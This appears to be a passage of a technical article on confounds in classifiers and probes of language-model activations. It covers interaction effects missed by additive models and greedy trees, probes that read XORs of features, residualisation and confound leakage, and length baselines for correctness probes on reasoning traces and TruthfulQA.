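Half of the short statements and half of the long ones are true, so knowing the length leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the label. Knowing the source alone doesn't reduce it either. But choosing the more common label for each combination of length and source predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. The label's entropy within each combination is 0.469 bits, so the two variables together provide 0.531 bits of information about the label.

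The chain rule for mutual information shows where those bits come from:

*I*(*Y*;*N*₁,*N*₂) = *I*(*Y*;*N*₁) + *I*(*Y*;*N*₂|*N*₁)

The last term is the information *N*₂ adds about *Y* once we know *N*₁. In the example, length contributes 0 bits and source then adds 0.531 bits. One-at-a-time screening estimates *I*(*Y*;*N*₁) and *I*(*Y*;*N*₂), which don't determine the last term. That term can be smaller than *I*(*Y*;*N*₂) if, for instance, longer statements mostly come from one source, so that length and source carry overlapping information about *Y*. It can also be larger, as it is in this example.

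Screening pairs isn't always enough either. If the label depends on whether an odd or even number of three conditions hold, and all eight combinations are equally common, each variable alone and each pair carries 0 bits of information about the label.

### What each method finds

| Method | Accuracy | Log loss | Information found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test or mutual information score for each variable | – | – | 0 bits |
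| Logistic regression on length and source | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Boosted one-split trees | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Logistic regression with a product term | 0.90 | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Trees that split on both variables | 0.90 | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |

Logistic regression gives length a single coefficient that has to serve both sources. Going from short to long lowers the log-odds of truth by 4.39 in source A and raises them by 4.39 in source B, so the best compromise is zero. A product term removes the problem. With *x*₁ = 1 for short and −1 for long, and *x*₂ = 1 for source A and −1 for source B, the model

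log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 2.20 *x*₁*x*₂

fits all four cells.

Boosted one-split trees fail for the same reason. Each tree splits on one variable, so their sum is a function of length plus a function of source. The course slides for SLDS LMU's *Introduction to Machine Learning* describe this as an additive model without interactions. Such a model can fit a curved effect of length, but it can't make that effect depend on the source. A two-level tree can represent this dependence by splitting on length and then on source within each branch.

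Accuracy is a poor measure of these failures. The cells are slightly uneven in a random training split, so the additive models get tiny coefficients instead of zeros. If those coefficients give one cell a different predicted label from the others, accuracy on new statements is either 0.70 or 0.30, depending on the cell. In both cases, log loss stays near 1 bit and AUC near 0.5.

### Why greedy trees can miss the pattern

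Most software builds trees greedily. At each node it picks the split that most reduces the error right away, without considering later splits. In the example, splitting first on length or source doesn't reduce the error.

With only those two columns this does no harm, since the tree splits on one of them arbitrarily and then on the other. But an irrelevant column, such as the weekday on which someone added the statement, nearly always has a slight chance association with the label, while length and source each have exactly none in these 1,000 statements. A greedy tree therefore splits on an irrelevant column first. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) describes this failure for exclusive-or data. Holding out some of the statements at random gives length and source slight associations in the training part, but these are typically weaker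 than those of the irrelevant columns. If the 1,000 statements were instead a random sample from a larger population with the same pattern, length and source would each be as likely as an irrelevant two-valued column to be chosen for the first split. With 20 such irrelevant columns, the tree would start with length or source about 1 time in 11.

Recording length as a number of words adds another difficulty. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) analyses exclusive-or data with numeric variables, where the first greedy split falls at an arbitrary value. A two-level tree then has no splits left to correct the resulting errors, but a third level would correct them.

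Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, consider *d* independent two-valued variables and a label that depends only on the exclusive-or of two of them. Neither of the two is associated with the label until the tree has split on the other. A greedy tree therefore needs exponentially many examples in *d*, and this lower bound also covers random forests and other greedy ensembles. A search over whole trees needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of *d*, so the greedy procedure misses information that is in the data.

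Geneticists have run into this problem with tables of thousands of variants. *SNP interaction detection with Random Forests in high-dimensional genetic data* reports that random forests model interactions well when there are few variables. With many variables, they reliably identify only variants that have some effect on their own, and do no better than logistic regressions on one variant at a time. A metadata table is a much easier case if it has a dozen columns, but may not be if it has hundreds of columns for individual prompt templates.

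Real data also tend to be less balanced than the example, which helps a greedy tree. Suppose 300 of the short statements came from source A and 200 from source B, with the same rates in every cell. Then 58% of the short statements would be true, against 50% of the long ones. Length alone would carry only about 0.005 bits of information about the label, but a greedy tree could use that to choose length for its first split. More data makes such a weak signal easier to distinguish from noise, though slowly. In the lower bound of Tan and colleagues, halving the single-variable effect quadruples the number of examples needed. If the effect is exactly zero, more data does not help the tree choose its first split.

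The simplest remedy is to allow deeper trees, perhaps four to six levels, and let cross-validation within the training data choose the depth. Boosting gives the pattern more chances, especially if each tree sees a random subset of the columns, because some trees will then start with length or source and the next split has a large gain. A more direct remedy is to include every pair explicitly. Twenty variables have 190 pairs, few enough for a regularised logistic regression with all the products. A generalised additive model with pairwise interactions does the same for curved effects. *BAM* (2026) gives its form:

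*g*(*y*) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

The last sum runs over pairs of variables, and the model can leave out pairs that don't matter.

### Locating the interaction after a high score

When a metadata-only classifier scores well, the analyst can check whether an interaction is responsible by refitting the classifier with one-split trees on the same training and test data. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) treats a gap between additive and full tree models as a sign that interaction terms are missing. In the example, the gap is the entire 0.531 bits. Logistic regression is a worse additive model for this comparison because it also misses curved effects of a single variable.

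The next step is to find which variables are involved by removing them one at a time. Removing either length or source loses 0.531 bits, which is all the information the two provide together, yet each fitted alone gives zero bits. Redundant variables show the opposite pattern, in which each predicts the label alone and removing just one loses little or nothing.

With many columns, a systematic search is better. *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (2022) describes one that first fits the single-variable effects and computes the remaining errors. It then fits small trees to those errors for each pair of variables and ranks the pairs by how much error is left. This finds length and source even though neither predicts anything alone. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) describes another method, Additive Groves, which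 compares a full model with one that cannot use a particular interaction. Testing interactions one at a time becomes slow beyond pairs, since the number of possible combinations of *p* variables grows as 2 to the power *p*. The best of 190 pairs will look somewhat predictive by luck, so the analyst should confirm it on examples not used in the ranking.

Two shortcuts are less reliable. One is to read variable importance scores from the fitted trees. Wright, Ziegler and König (2016), in *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*, simulated genetic data and found that one common score picked up interacting variables in most scenarios, but that stronger single-variable effects elsewhere masked them. The other is to compare the two branches under a tree's first split. If two variables have purely additive effects, both branches should split on the second variable in the same way,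 so a difference suggests an interaction. But *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature* points out that in finite samples the branches almost never match, even without an interaction.

Once the analyst has a candidate pair of variables, a table of label rates and counts by cell largely shows whether they interact. With 250 statements in a cell, a rate of 90% has a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 94%, so the pattern in the example is clear. The comparison should use log-odds. Suppose 50% of short statements and 90% of long ones are true in one source, while the rates in another are 90% and 98.8%. The percentages rise by 40 and 8.8 points, but the log-odds rise by 2.20 in both sources, so an additive logistic regression fits the table perfectly.

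### Whether a linear probe could exploit the combination

A linear probe is also an additive model, with the dimensions of the activations as its variables. If the activations only had one direction for length and another for source, a linear probe would fail on this dataset just as logistic regression does. Single-layer neural networks have the same limitation. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) credits Minsky and Papert with the 1969 criticism that such networks cannot compute an exclusive-or, and notes that one hidden layer is enough to do it. A language model has many nonlinear layers before the point where the probe is applied. If those layers have produced a direction for the combination of length and source, a linear probe can score 90% on the 1,000 statements without detecting truth.

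In 2023 and 2024, forum users disputed whether models do this for arbitrary pairs of features. Rohin Shah, a co-author of a Google DeepMind paper on probing, suggested that a model which linearly represents two features will often also represent their exclusive-or, even when it has no obvious use. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, thought this absurd and ran experiments to refute it. He took statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" before half and "Bob:" before the rest. He then trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop. The probes predicted with perfect or near-perfect accuracy whether exactly one of two conditions held, that the speaker was Alice and that the statement contained "not". Marks found similar accuracy in every variation he tried and conceded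 the point.

As a control, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameters, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the statistics of the weights. Probes could still read the name and the negation from this "reset" network. They could not read the exclusive-or with more than 75% accuracy, which a probe can reach by detecting whether the name is Alice or the statement is negated, or both, since that matches the exclusive-or in three of the four combinations. Marks concluded that the representation was not just a result of having thousands of dimensions.

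One commenter objected that there is no reason to expect a scrambled network to have good general-purpose representations, so the control does not rule out a by-product of ordinary training. Fabien Roger passed artificial features through small random networks and found that the exclusive-or became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Others questioned the data because some control probes scored well below 50%. Marks suggested that the cause was the small dataset, which had only 1,500 statements of each kind. If a balanced group of statements, such as those about India, has more true ones in the training set, it must have more false ones in the test set. A commenter who had questioned the scores agreed. Marks also ran a similar experiment with 10,000 inputs.

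Attempts to reproduce the result elsewhere had mixed results. A commenter who combined the speaker's name with the sentiment of Amazon reviews, in an unnamed model, got over 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on the exclusive-or. Another, using the very small model Pythia-70m, got above 75% on the exclusive-or only in the last layer and at one stage of training. A contributor proved that representing the exclusive-or of every subset of *n* features takes at least 2 to the power *n*/2 dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, enough for at most 24 features, so a model cannot represent arbitrary combinations of everything it tracks, though representing only the exclusive-ors of pairs takes far fewer dimensions.

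Newgas (2025) offers a mechanism in *Compressed Computation*. He trained a small network on 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, to report for every pair whether both were active. For any given pair, the neurons formed four groups that respond differently to the two inputs. A weighted sum of the groups can reproduce any rule about the pair, including the exclusive-or, which the network was never trained to compute. Reading the exclusive-or takes larger weights than reading a plain feature, so a probe with a penalty on large weights will usually use the plain feature when both fit the training data. This could explain why Marks's truth probe worked on Bob's statements after training only on Alice's. The penalty offers less protection against the confound here, because neither length nor source predicts the label alone, and the only simpler alternative is a direction for truth, if the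 model has one.

The evidence is stronger for combinations that help a model do its task. Jayabahu also tested a version of the secret-bit game whose prompt gives only the lengths of two queues and a rule, such as "the bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q". The bit is the exclusive-or of which queue is longer and which way round the rule goes. In Gemma-2-9B, a linear probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to an AUC of 1.000. A probe of this kind still scored 0.93 to 0.98 in the later layers when it was frozen and applied to differently worded prompts.

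Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained truth probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, these probes had an AUC near 0 on negated statements, so they ranked nearly all the false ones above the true ones. A combination of two variables misled them, a feature that flips under negation and is therefore an exclusive-or of truth and negation. In this case the feature may only record whether the city and country belong together. At layer 7 it explained about 38% of the truth-related variance in the activations, against roughly 10% for a direction that tracks truth regardless of negation. The two explained equal shares at layer 12, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated.

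An analyst should therefore assume that a linear probe might read the combination of two prominent features, such as length and source, depending on the model and the layer. The analyst can check this by training a linear probe to predict the combination itself, on statements where the combination is unrelated to truth. If no such probe beats the 75% accuracy of an "or" rule, the activations probably don't encode the combination in a form that a linear probe could fully use.

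### Balancing one variable at a time

The usual way to fix a confound is to balance the dataset so that true and false statements are equally common at each value of the nuisance variable. The 1,000 statements are already balanced for length and for source separately. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give an example with four texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, yet the word pairs determine the label. A classifier that memorised the pairs would misclassify "not very good".

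Balancing the combination means equalising the labels within each cell. One way is to discard statements with the more common label. Each cell of the example has only 25 statements with the rarer label, so this leaves 50 per cell and discards 800 of the 1,000. Weighting statements with the rarer label nine times as heavily keeps all 1,000, but the estimates are then about as noisy as they would be with 360 equally weighted statements. Collecting 200 more statements with the rarer label for each cell avoids both the discarding and the added noise.

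Adding variables soon produces too many cells for any dataset to fill. Four length bands, five sources, two formats, six writing models and three temperatures make 720 cells, or an average of 1.4 statements per cell in a dataset of 1,000. A cell with one statement cannot contain both labels, and some combinations, such as study and strain in pooled mouse data, may not occur at all. Balancing pairs of variables is a workable compromise. Ten two-valued variables have 1,024 full combinations but only 45 pairs, and each pair divides 1,000 statements into four cells averaging 250. Patterns that involve three or more variables can remain after pairs are balanced, so the analyst should refit the metadata-only classifier, with deep trees, after every round of balancing.

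Schwartz and Stanovsky also warn against balancing too much. If curators balance every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, the text no longer predicts the label, so a model has nothing to learn. Balancing metadata carries less of this risk, because a statement of any length or source can be true or false. The risk increases if the metadata table includes columns that partly encode the content.

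Even successful balancing only removes a nuisance variable's association with the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) found that after training on balanced data, one nuisance feature, the number of words two sentences share, was at least as easy to extract from the model's representation as before. Balancing may also fail to improve performance on new data. *When More is Less* (2023) equalised disease rates between pairs of hospitals before training a classifier on both. This often raised performance on the worst-served group of patients, but in many cases training on data from a single hospital still worked better.

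## Reasoning traces and code, where length and position predict correctness

Researchers often train probes to predict whether a language model's answer will be right. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and the text of each attempt is called a trace. Traces that end in wrong answers tend to be longer, which makes length an obvious confound. Two studies from 2026 compared probes with simple features such as length, one on long mathematical traces and the other on programming tasks.

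### Eleven text features against a hidden-state probe

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil and colleagues studied the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions (4B and 8B) of Qwen3, an open-weight reasoning model. They sampled about four traces from each version for each of 35,854 hard mathematics problems, which made 144,000 traces per version. About 80% of the 4B traces and 83% of the 8B traces ended in the right answer.

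They divided each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. The probe reads the hidden states of layers 23 and 24 at one token per step and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. It has more than 15 million parameters, which makes it far more powerful than a linear probe. They kept all traces of a problem on the same side of the split.

The competing classifier, which the team calls the text baseline, uses no hidden states. It consists of gradient-boosted trees on eleven features of the trace's text, which the paper describes in groups:

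- how densely the trace contains sentences with a certain role, such as verification, derivation or backtracking (lists of cue words assign the roles)
- statistics on the transitions from one role to another
- the position of the final answer
- the number of sentences
- the mean length of the sentences

| AUC on held-out problems | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the eleven features | 0.755 | 0.738 |
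| Boosted trees on the eleven features | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Boosted trees with the probe's score added | 0.815 | 0.813 |

Only the last three groups, apparently one feature each, describe the form of a trace, while the role densities and transitions depend on its content. If a sentence such as "wait, that can't be right" counts as backtracking, a trace with many such sentences may be one in which the model ran into a contradiction. That is evidence about correctness, not a nuisance. The score of 0.778 is therefore not strictly a metadata-only score, and the paper gives no score for the three features of form alone. The comparison shows how much a probe gains over a simple reading of the text.

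The probe is only slightly better than the trees. The trees' margin above the chance level of 0.5 is 89% of the probe's at 4B and 88% at 8B. Adding the probe's score to the trees as an extra feature raised AUC by 0.037 at 4B and 0.041 at 8B. The combined classifier is barely better than the probe alone, so the text features add almost nothing to the probe's score. This could happen if the probe had picked up verification, backtracking and length from the hidden states, along with a little other information, or if it reached the same predictions in a different way.

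### A margin fixed in advance

With this many traces, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The probe's AUC was 0.035 higher than the trees' at 4B (95% interval 0.032 to 0.039) and 0.036 higher at 8B (0.032 to 0.040). Before evaluating any probe, Subhnil and colleagues had set a stricter condition. They would count a probe as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the strongest baseline without hidden states by 0.05 in AUC, with an interval that excluded zero. At both sizes, the interval excluded zero but the lead was below 0.05.

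A weaker baseline, logistic regression on the same eleven features, would have reversed the conclusion. The probe beat it by 0.059 at 4B and 0.071 at 8B, both above the margin. The trees had the same inputs as the regression, so they did better because they could represent curved effects or interactions that the regression could not.

The 0.05 margin is a convention that keeps the researchers from deciding what counts as a large lead after seeing the result, but the verdict is arbitrary for leads close to 0.05. The team also trained a classifier to distinguish two kinds of failed problem, using features computed inside layers 19 to 24. The classifier beat the strongest of twelve baselines by 0.055 at 8B, which passed, and by 0.049 at 4B, which failed. Both intervals include 0.05, and the paper does not claim a real difference between the two models. The size of the lead and its interval are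 more informative than the verdict alone. Missing the margin also doesn't show that the hidden states add nothing, since the interval for the conditional gain excludes zero.

### Locating the step where a trace fails

To distinguish the ways a trace can go wrong, the team restarted the model from many points along each wrong trace and recorded how often the continuations reached the right answer. In some traces, the model almost never succeeded, even from the beginning. In others, which the paper calls near misses, success remained possible until the end. In the rest, the model could succeed at first but lost that ability at a failing step, defined as the first step from which the success rate stays at or below 10%.

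The correctness probe is worst at detecting traces that failed partway. At 8B, it gave a probability of at least 0.5 to 81% of them, compared with 47% of the near misses. Trace length, answer position, problem difficulty and the chance of success from the start explain much of this gap. Controlling for them shrank it from 35 percentage points to 12 at 8B, and from 22 to 4 at 4B. The team had decided in advance to require a remaining gap of at least 8 points, so only the 8B result counted. A second probe, trained on the success rates using the same hidden states, ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order. The order therefore depends on how the probe is trained, but the two probes differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

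The researchers then tried to find the failing step from the hidden states. Their baseline, the length rule, guesses a fixed fraction *f* of the way through a trace of *L* steps:

predicted step = round(*f* × (*L* − 1))

The team fitted *f* on separate problems and counted a prediction as a hit if it fell within two steps of the failing step. At 4B, a probe trained specifically to pick out the failing step got 46.3% of 2,289 held-out traces right, and the length rule got 46.9%. The probe didn't beat the rule in any of ten training runs. The interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to +1.4 points, so the result is best described as a tie. At 8B, the team tested only a probe that estimates the success rate at each step. It scored 43% or 40%, depending on its inputs, against 50% for the rule.

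The rule can compete because the median failing step is 70% of the way through the trace at 4B and 75% at 8B. If *f* is 0.75 and a trace has nine steps, numbered 0 to 8, the rule predicts step 6. Any failing step from 4 to 8 counts as a hit, which covers five of the nine positions, including the most likely ones. In a trace with 33 steps, the rule predicts step 24 and covers only steps 22 to 26, so failing steps must cluster more tightly for the rule to do as well.

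The definition probably pushes failing steps towards the end. A trace counts as failed only after the last point from which the model could still succeed. The team ran eight continuations from most points, so a single success gives a rate of 12.5%, which is above the threshold. One lucky continuation near the end of a trace is therefore enough to make the failing step late.

Position also accounts for most of the drop in the correctness probe's score at the failing step. The probe scored that step lower than other steps of the same trace, by 0.021 at 4B and 0.035 at 8B, which could suggest that it detects the failure. When the team compared the failing step only with steps at a similar relative position, the difference fell to 0.002 at 4B, with an interval that includes zero, and 0.005 at 8B.

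The hidden states may still contain information about where a trace fails. The labels are noisy because they rest on a handful of continuations per point. The team also read the hidden states at slightly wrong positions, and for about half of the traces the state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step. The average of five probes beat the length rule by 2.6 points under one training setting, with an interval from 0.2 to 5.0, and by 1.7 points under another, with an interval that included zero. The hidden states probably contain some information beyond length, but no single probe turned it into better predictions.

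### How much the length effect varies

Length alone can predict correctness much better than the eleven features did. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on five benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with open-ended answers, output length predicted correctness with an AUC between 0.838 and 0.929. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the AUC was between 0.521 and 0.798.

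Studies disagree somewhat about the cause. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, found that length became a useful signal only after developers had trained a model to reason. It then predicted correctness about as well as asking the model how confident it was. But in Althoubi's data, Gemma-3-27B had the highest score on MATH-500 without any such training. Althoubi attributes the difference to Devic and colleagues' use of mostly knowledge and multiple-choice questions, where the answers of a model not trained to reason hardly vary in length.

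How well length predicts correctness also depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts each model's MATH-500 traces into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 is much less accurate on its longest traces, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking still gets 84.4% of its longest group right, only a few points below its best group. If researchers pool traces from several models, length can also partly reveal which model produced a trace. *U-Space* (2026) reports a second peak in the distribution of trace lengths on TriviaQA because the models differ in how much they typically write. A metadata table for pooled traces should therefore include both the model and the length.

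Some features measure length without appearing to. Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the output of Qwen3-8B. The count predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.807, but removing the part that length predicts lowered the AUC to 0.474, slightly below chance. Longer traces contain more words of every kind. Dividing the count by length gave an AUC of 0.611. The role densities in the study by Subhnil and colleagues are less prone to this problem than raw counts would be.

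Length can also affect the label itself, because graders usually mark an answer wrong if a token limit cuts it off. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that with a limit of 224 tokens, only 60.6% of a small model's answers to school mathematics problems were marked correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grader could read were correct. Under the shorter limit, many labels reflected whether the model had finished in time. An analyst should check how many wrong answers hit the limit before attributing a length effect to reasoning.

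### Prompt length and code

The probe in Di Cicco's study reads the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code, so it can't use the length of the output directly. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. Qwen3-4B solved 40.1% of them on the first attempt.

The probe reached an AUC of 0.881, which is 0.224 higher than prompt length alone (0.657). Although this lead is about six times the one in the mathematics study, the two are not comparable, because the baseline there used eleven features rather than one. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from the activations, a new probe still reached 0.842.

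A test based only on prompt length does not rule out several other obvious explanations for a probe's score. LiveCodeBench labels each task as easy, medium or hard, and records its contest website and date. Tasks from different websites have different formats, and a model may have seen the older ones in training. Di Cicco also limited the model to 1,024 new tokens per attempt, so it was more likely to fail tasks that need long programs. A probe that recognised "a hard problem from this website" could score well without detecting anything specific to the code the model was about to write. Training boosted trees on difficulty, website, date and prompt length, with the same 50 splits, would test this with very little compute.

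An experiment by Kirin suggests that such variables can make a large difference. He trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning about synthetic logic questions, using only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. Because the probe read the same number of tokens in every example, the length of this text could not predict the label. On 1,164 questions, adding the hidden states to a baseline of token probabilities raised the AUC by 0.153. Kirin then added six facts about each question to the baseline, including the length of the prompt and the number of reasoning steps the proof requires. The gain from the hidden states fell to 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

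Part of that fall came from correcting an error in the method. Kirin had originally compressed the hidden states and baseline features together before fitting the combined classifier. Because there were 24,576 hidden dimensions and only a handful of baseline features, the baseline features got just 0.011% of the weight in one dataset. They had effectively no influence on the combined classifier, which scored exactly the same as the hidden states alone. He fixed this by compressing only the hidden states and adding the baseline features afterwards. Identical scores like these are a warning sign in any measurement of conditional gain.

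### Residualisation step by step

Di Cicco's figure of 0.842 comes from residualisation, which regresses the activations on the nuisance variables and subtracts the predictions. The procedure below uses prompt length *n* as the only nuisance variable.

1. Take one dimension of the activations, *a*ⱼ, and fit a linear regression on the training examples: *a*ⱼ = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ*n* + *r*ⱼ. The residual *r*ⱼ is whatever the line doesn't predict.
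2. Do the same for every other dimension. Di Cicco's model has 2,560.
3. Use the fitted lines to compute residuals for the test examples too. The lines must come from the training examples alone, or information from the test set would affect the features.
4. Train a new probe on the training residuals and score it on the test residuals.
5. Repeat all of this for every split.

On the training data, each residual has zero correlation with length. So does any weighted sum of the residuals, including a linear probe's output before it is converted to a probability.

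An activation can have zero correlation with prompt length and still depend on it. Suppose that a third of the prompts have 100 tokens, a third have 200 and a third have 300, and that one activation is 1 for the 200-token prompts and 0 for the others. The best-fitting line through these points is flat, at 1/3. Residualisation therefore subtracts 1/3 from every value, leaving 2/3 for the 200-token prompts and −1/3 for the rest. A linear probe can still identify the 200-token prompts perfectly. If the model solves those prompts more often, the probe still benefits from length after residualisation.

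A regression with separate terms for length and source also fails to remove any activation that encodes their exclusive-or, as in the 1,000 statements where the label depended on both. The analyst can add squares, products or length bands to the regression, or replace it with boosted trees. But a more flexible regression is more likely to fit noise in the training activations, which makes the training residuals too small and systematically different from the test residuals.

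Nonlinear remnants of prompt length are probably a minor concern in Di Cicco's data. Boosted trees, a random forest and a small neural network all predicted success from prompt length no better than logistic regression did, so there is little sign of a curved relationship between the two. Length alone seems unable to produce an AUC much above 0.657, so a remnant of it could hardly explain the residualised probe's 0.842. Di Cicco uses 0.657 as the threshold the residualised probe must exceed, which is stricter than necessary for showing that the activations add something. If the removal of length were complete, any AUC reliably above 0.5 would be enough.

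Subhnil and colleagues residualised the output of their probe instead of its inputs. They regressed its log-odds on trace length, difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer was a number. The AUC then fell from 0.81 to 0.73 at 4B and 0.72 at 8B. This method evaluates the probe already trained. Residualising the activations and retraining allows the new probe to use other information, so it comes closer to measuring what the activations contain.

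### How removing a confound can add it

Residualisation can also add information about a confound to features that had almost none. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in medical and other tabular data.

If a feature is always 0 or 1, and equals 1 for 50% of the examples from source A and 52% of those from source B, it barely helps predict the source. When the confound has two values, as source does here, residualisation just subtracts each group's average. The values from source A become −0.50 and 0.50, and those from source B become −0.52 and 0.48. Each of the four values now occurs in only one source, so a decision tree can identify the source of every example with three splits. If source predicts the label, the tree's score rises. A linear classifier can't take advantage of this, because the two sources alternate along the scale.

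As an extreme test, Hamdan and colleagues used the label itself as the confound. When they "removed" it from data about bank customers, a small decision tree's AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98. They repeated the test after shuffling each feature, so that the features contained no information about the label. The tree's AUC was 0.48 without the removal and 0.99 with it. Across ten datasets, removing the label raised the scores of random forests in seven and of single trees in eight. Logistic regression scores fell, as one would hope.

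Realistic confounds can cause the same problem. The 2022 preprint of *Confound-leakage* includes a classifier that detects attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from speech recordings. After the team removed age, sex, education and a depression score from the features, the AUC of a random forest rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Removing only the depression score raised it to 0.91, and even shuffled features gave 0.84 after that step. The classifier had come to detect depression, which is common among people with ADHD. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports that a model that predicts test results from speech did slightly better after sex, age and education were removed.

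Residualising on length is fairly safe for a linear probe on ordinary activations. It is less safe for a nonlinear probe, particularly on sparse features, which interpretability researchers extract from activations and which are exactly zero for most inputs. Residualisation changes each of those zeros to −(*α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ*n*), where *n* is the length. Unless the slope *β*ⱼ is zero, the length can be calculated exactly from that value.

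A score that rises after residualisation is a reason to check for a leak, though residualisation can also raise the score by removing noise. The analyst can shuffle the features, residualise them and retrain the classifier. If it still beats chance, the procedure is leaking. A score at chance is less conclusive, because in one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, ordinary shuffling missed a leak that showed up only when they shuffled within each value of the confound. Di Cicco's score fell after residualisation and the probe is linear, so there is no sign of a leak there.

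### The over-adjustment objection

Removing length may be a mistake even when it is done perfectly. Hard problems cause both long traces and wrong answers. If a probe detects that a problem is hard for the model, it has found a real signal directly relevant to correctness. Removing length takes away part of that signal, which statisticians call over-adjustment.

A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a probe measures difficulty perfectly, and length has a correlation of 0.8 with difficulty but no other connection with correctness. The part of the probe's score that remains after linear residualisation on length has a correlation with difficulty of

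√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

Its correlation with correctness therefore falls by 40%, although the probe never used length. For the same reason, the fall from 0.81 to 0.73 in the mathematics study does not measure how much of the probe's success was spurious, especially since difficulty was one of the five variables removed. Althoubi's hedging words are open to the same objection, because if uncertainty makes a model both hedge more and write more, regressing out length removes some of the uncertainty.

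The objection assumes that length reflects difficulty, which isn't always true. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) finds some agreement between the two on problems similar to a model's training data, but none on problems with a different structure. Devic and colleagues report that length still predicts correctness after they adjust for difficulty, so length can't be just a proxy for difficulty.

Whether difficulty is a nuisance depends on what the researcher claims. A warning system that flags probable errors can legitimately do so by recognising hard problems. But difficulty is a confound if the researcher claims that the model has some internal sign that this particular answer is wrong. The researcher can then compare right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty fixed without a regression.

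Kirin tested his probe on 73 held-out pairs of answers to the logic questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of pairs, with an interval from 64% to 83%. Difficulty can't explain that result, but timing might, because the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier in most pairs. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was correct in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer reached its conclusion first and 52% of the others. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe. The hidden states thus seem to show that the model is rushing to a conclusion, which a reader could also see in the text. The same comparison on school mathematics problems gave 53%, with an interval that includes chance.

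The over-adjustment objection also has a practical reply. A probe needs access to the model's activations and labelled training examples, while counting tokens needs neither. The probe should therefore predict errors better than the count does, whatever the reason length predicts them. Althoubi argues that if a signal doesn't beat length, nobody has shown that it measures anything length doesn't, and he recommends reporting the length-only score beside every new signal. Devic and colleagues also propose trace length as a standard baseline.

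Conditional gain suits this practical comparison, and it avoids over-adjustment because it leaves the activations intact. In the mathematics study, the gain over the text features was about 0.04 AUC. Whether those features predict correctness by reflecting difficulty doesn't matter for this comparison.

A probe that only matches length on one benchmark could still predict correctness better on new problems, because length transfers badly. In all eight of Althoubi's models, the AUC for predicting correctness from length was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500. In six of the models, no other signal lost as much. The researcher still has to test both the probe and length on the new problems.

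The baseline must also use only information available when the probe runs. Trace length is known only once the trace is complete, so it is a fair baseline for the correctness probe of Subhnil and colleagues, which they scored at the final step. Di Cicco's probe runs before the model has written anything, so its baseline can use only the prompt length and whatever else is recorded about the task. For a monitor meant to stop a failing trace halfway through, every baseline feature has to come from the first half.

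## Truthfulness and hallucination datasets, where answer style predicts the label

Many datasets for training truth and hallucination probes give each question a right and a wrong answer. People or language models wrote the wrong answers, and a classifier can use their writing habits to predict the label without any information about the subject.

### Six style features on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is a widely used benchmark of questions about common misconceptions. In January 2025 its developers released a two-choice version, which pairs one correct and one incorrect answer for each of 790 questions. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tested whether style alone reveals which answer is correct. They computed six features from each of the 1,580 answers, ignoring the question:

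- whether the answer opens with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
- how many negation words it contains
- the share of hedging words, such as "might" or "usually"
- the number of words
- the average length of the words
- the number of different words divided by the total number of words

They fitted a logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation, keeping both answers to a question in the same fold. It classified 68.9% of the held-out answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. Because the labels are balanced, Fano's inequality implies that the six features carry at least 0.11 bits of information about the label.

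The team then removed features and refitted the classifier:

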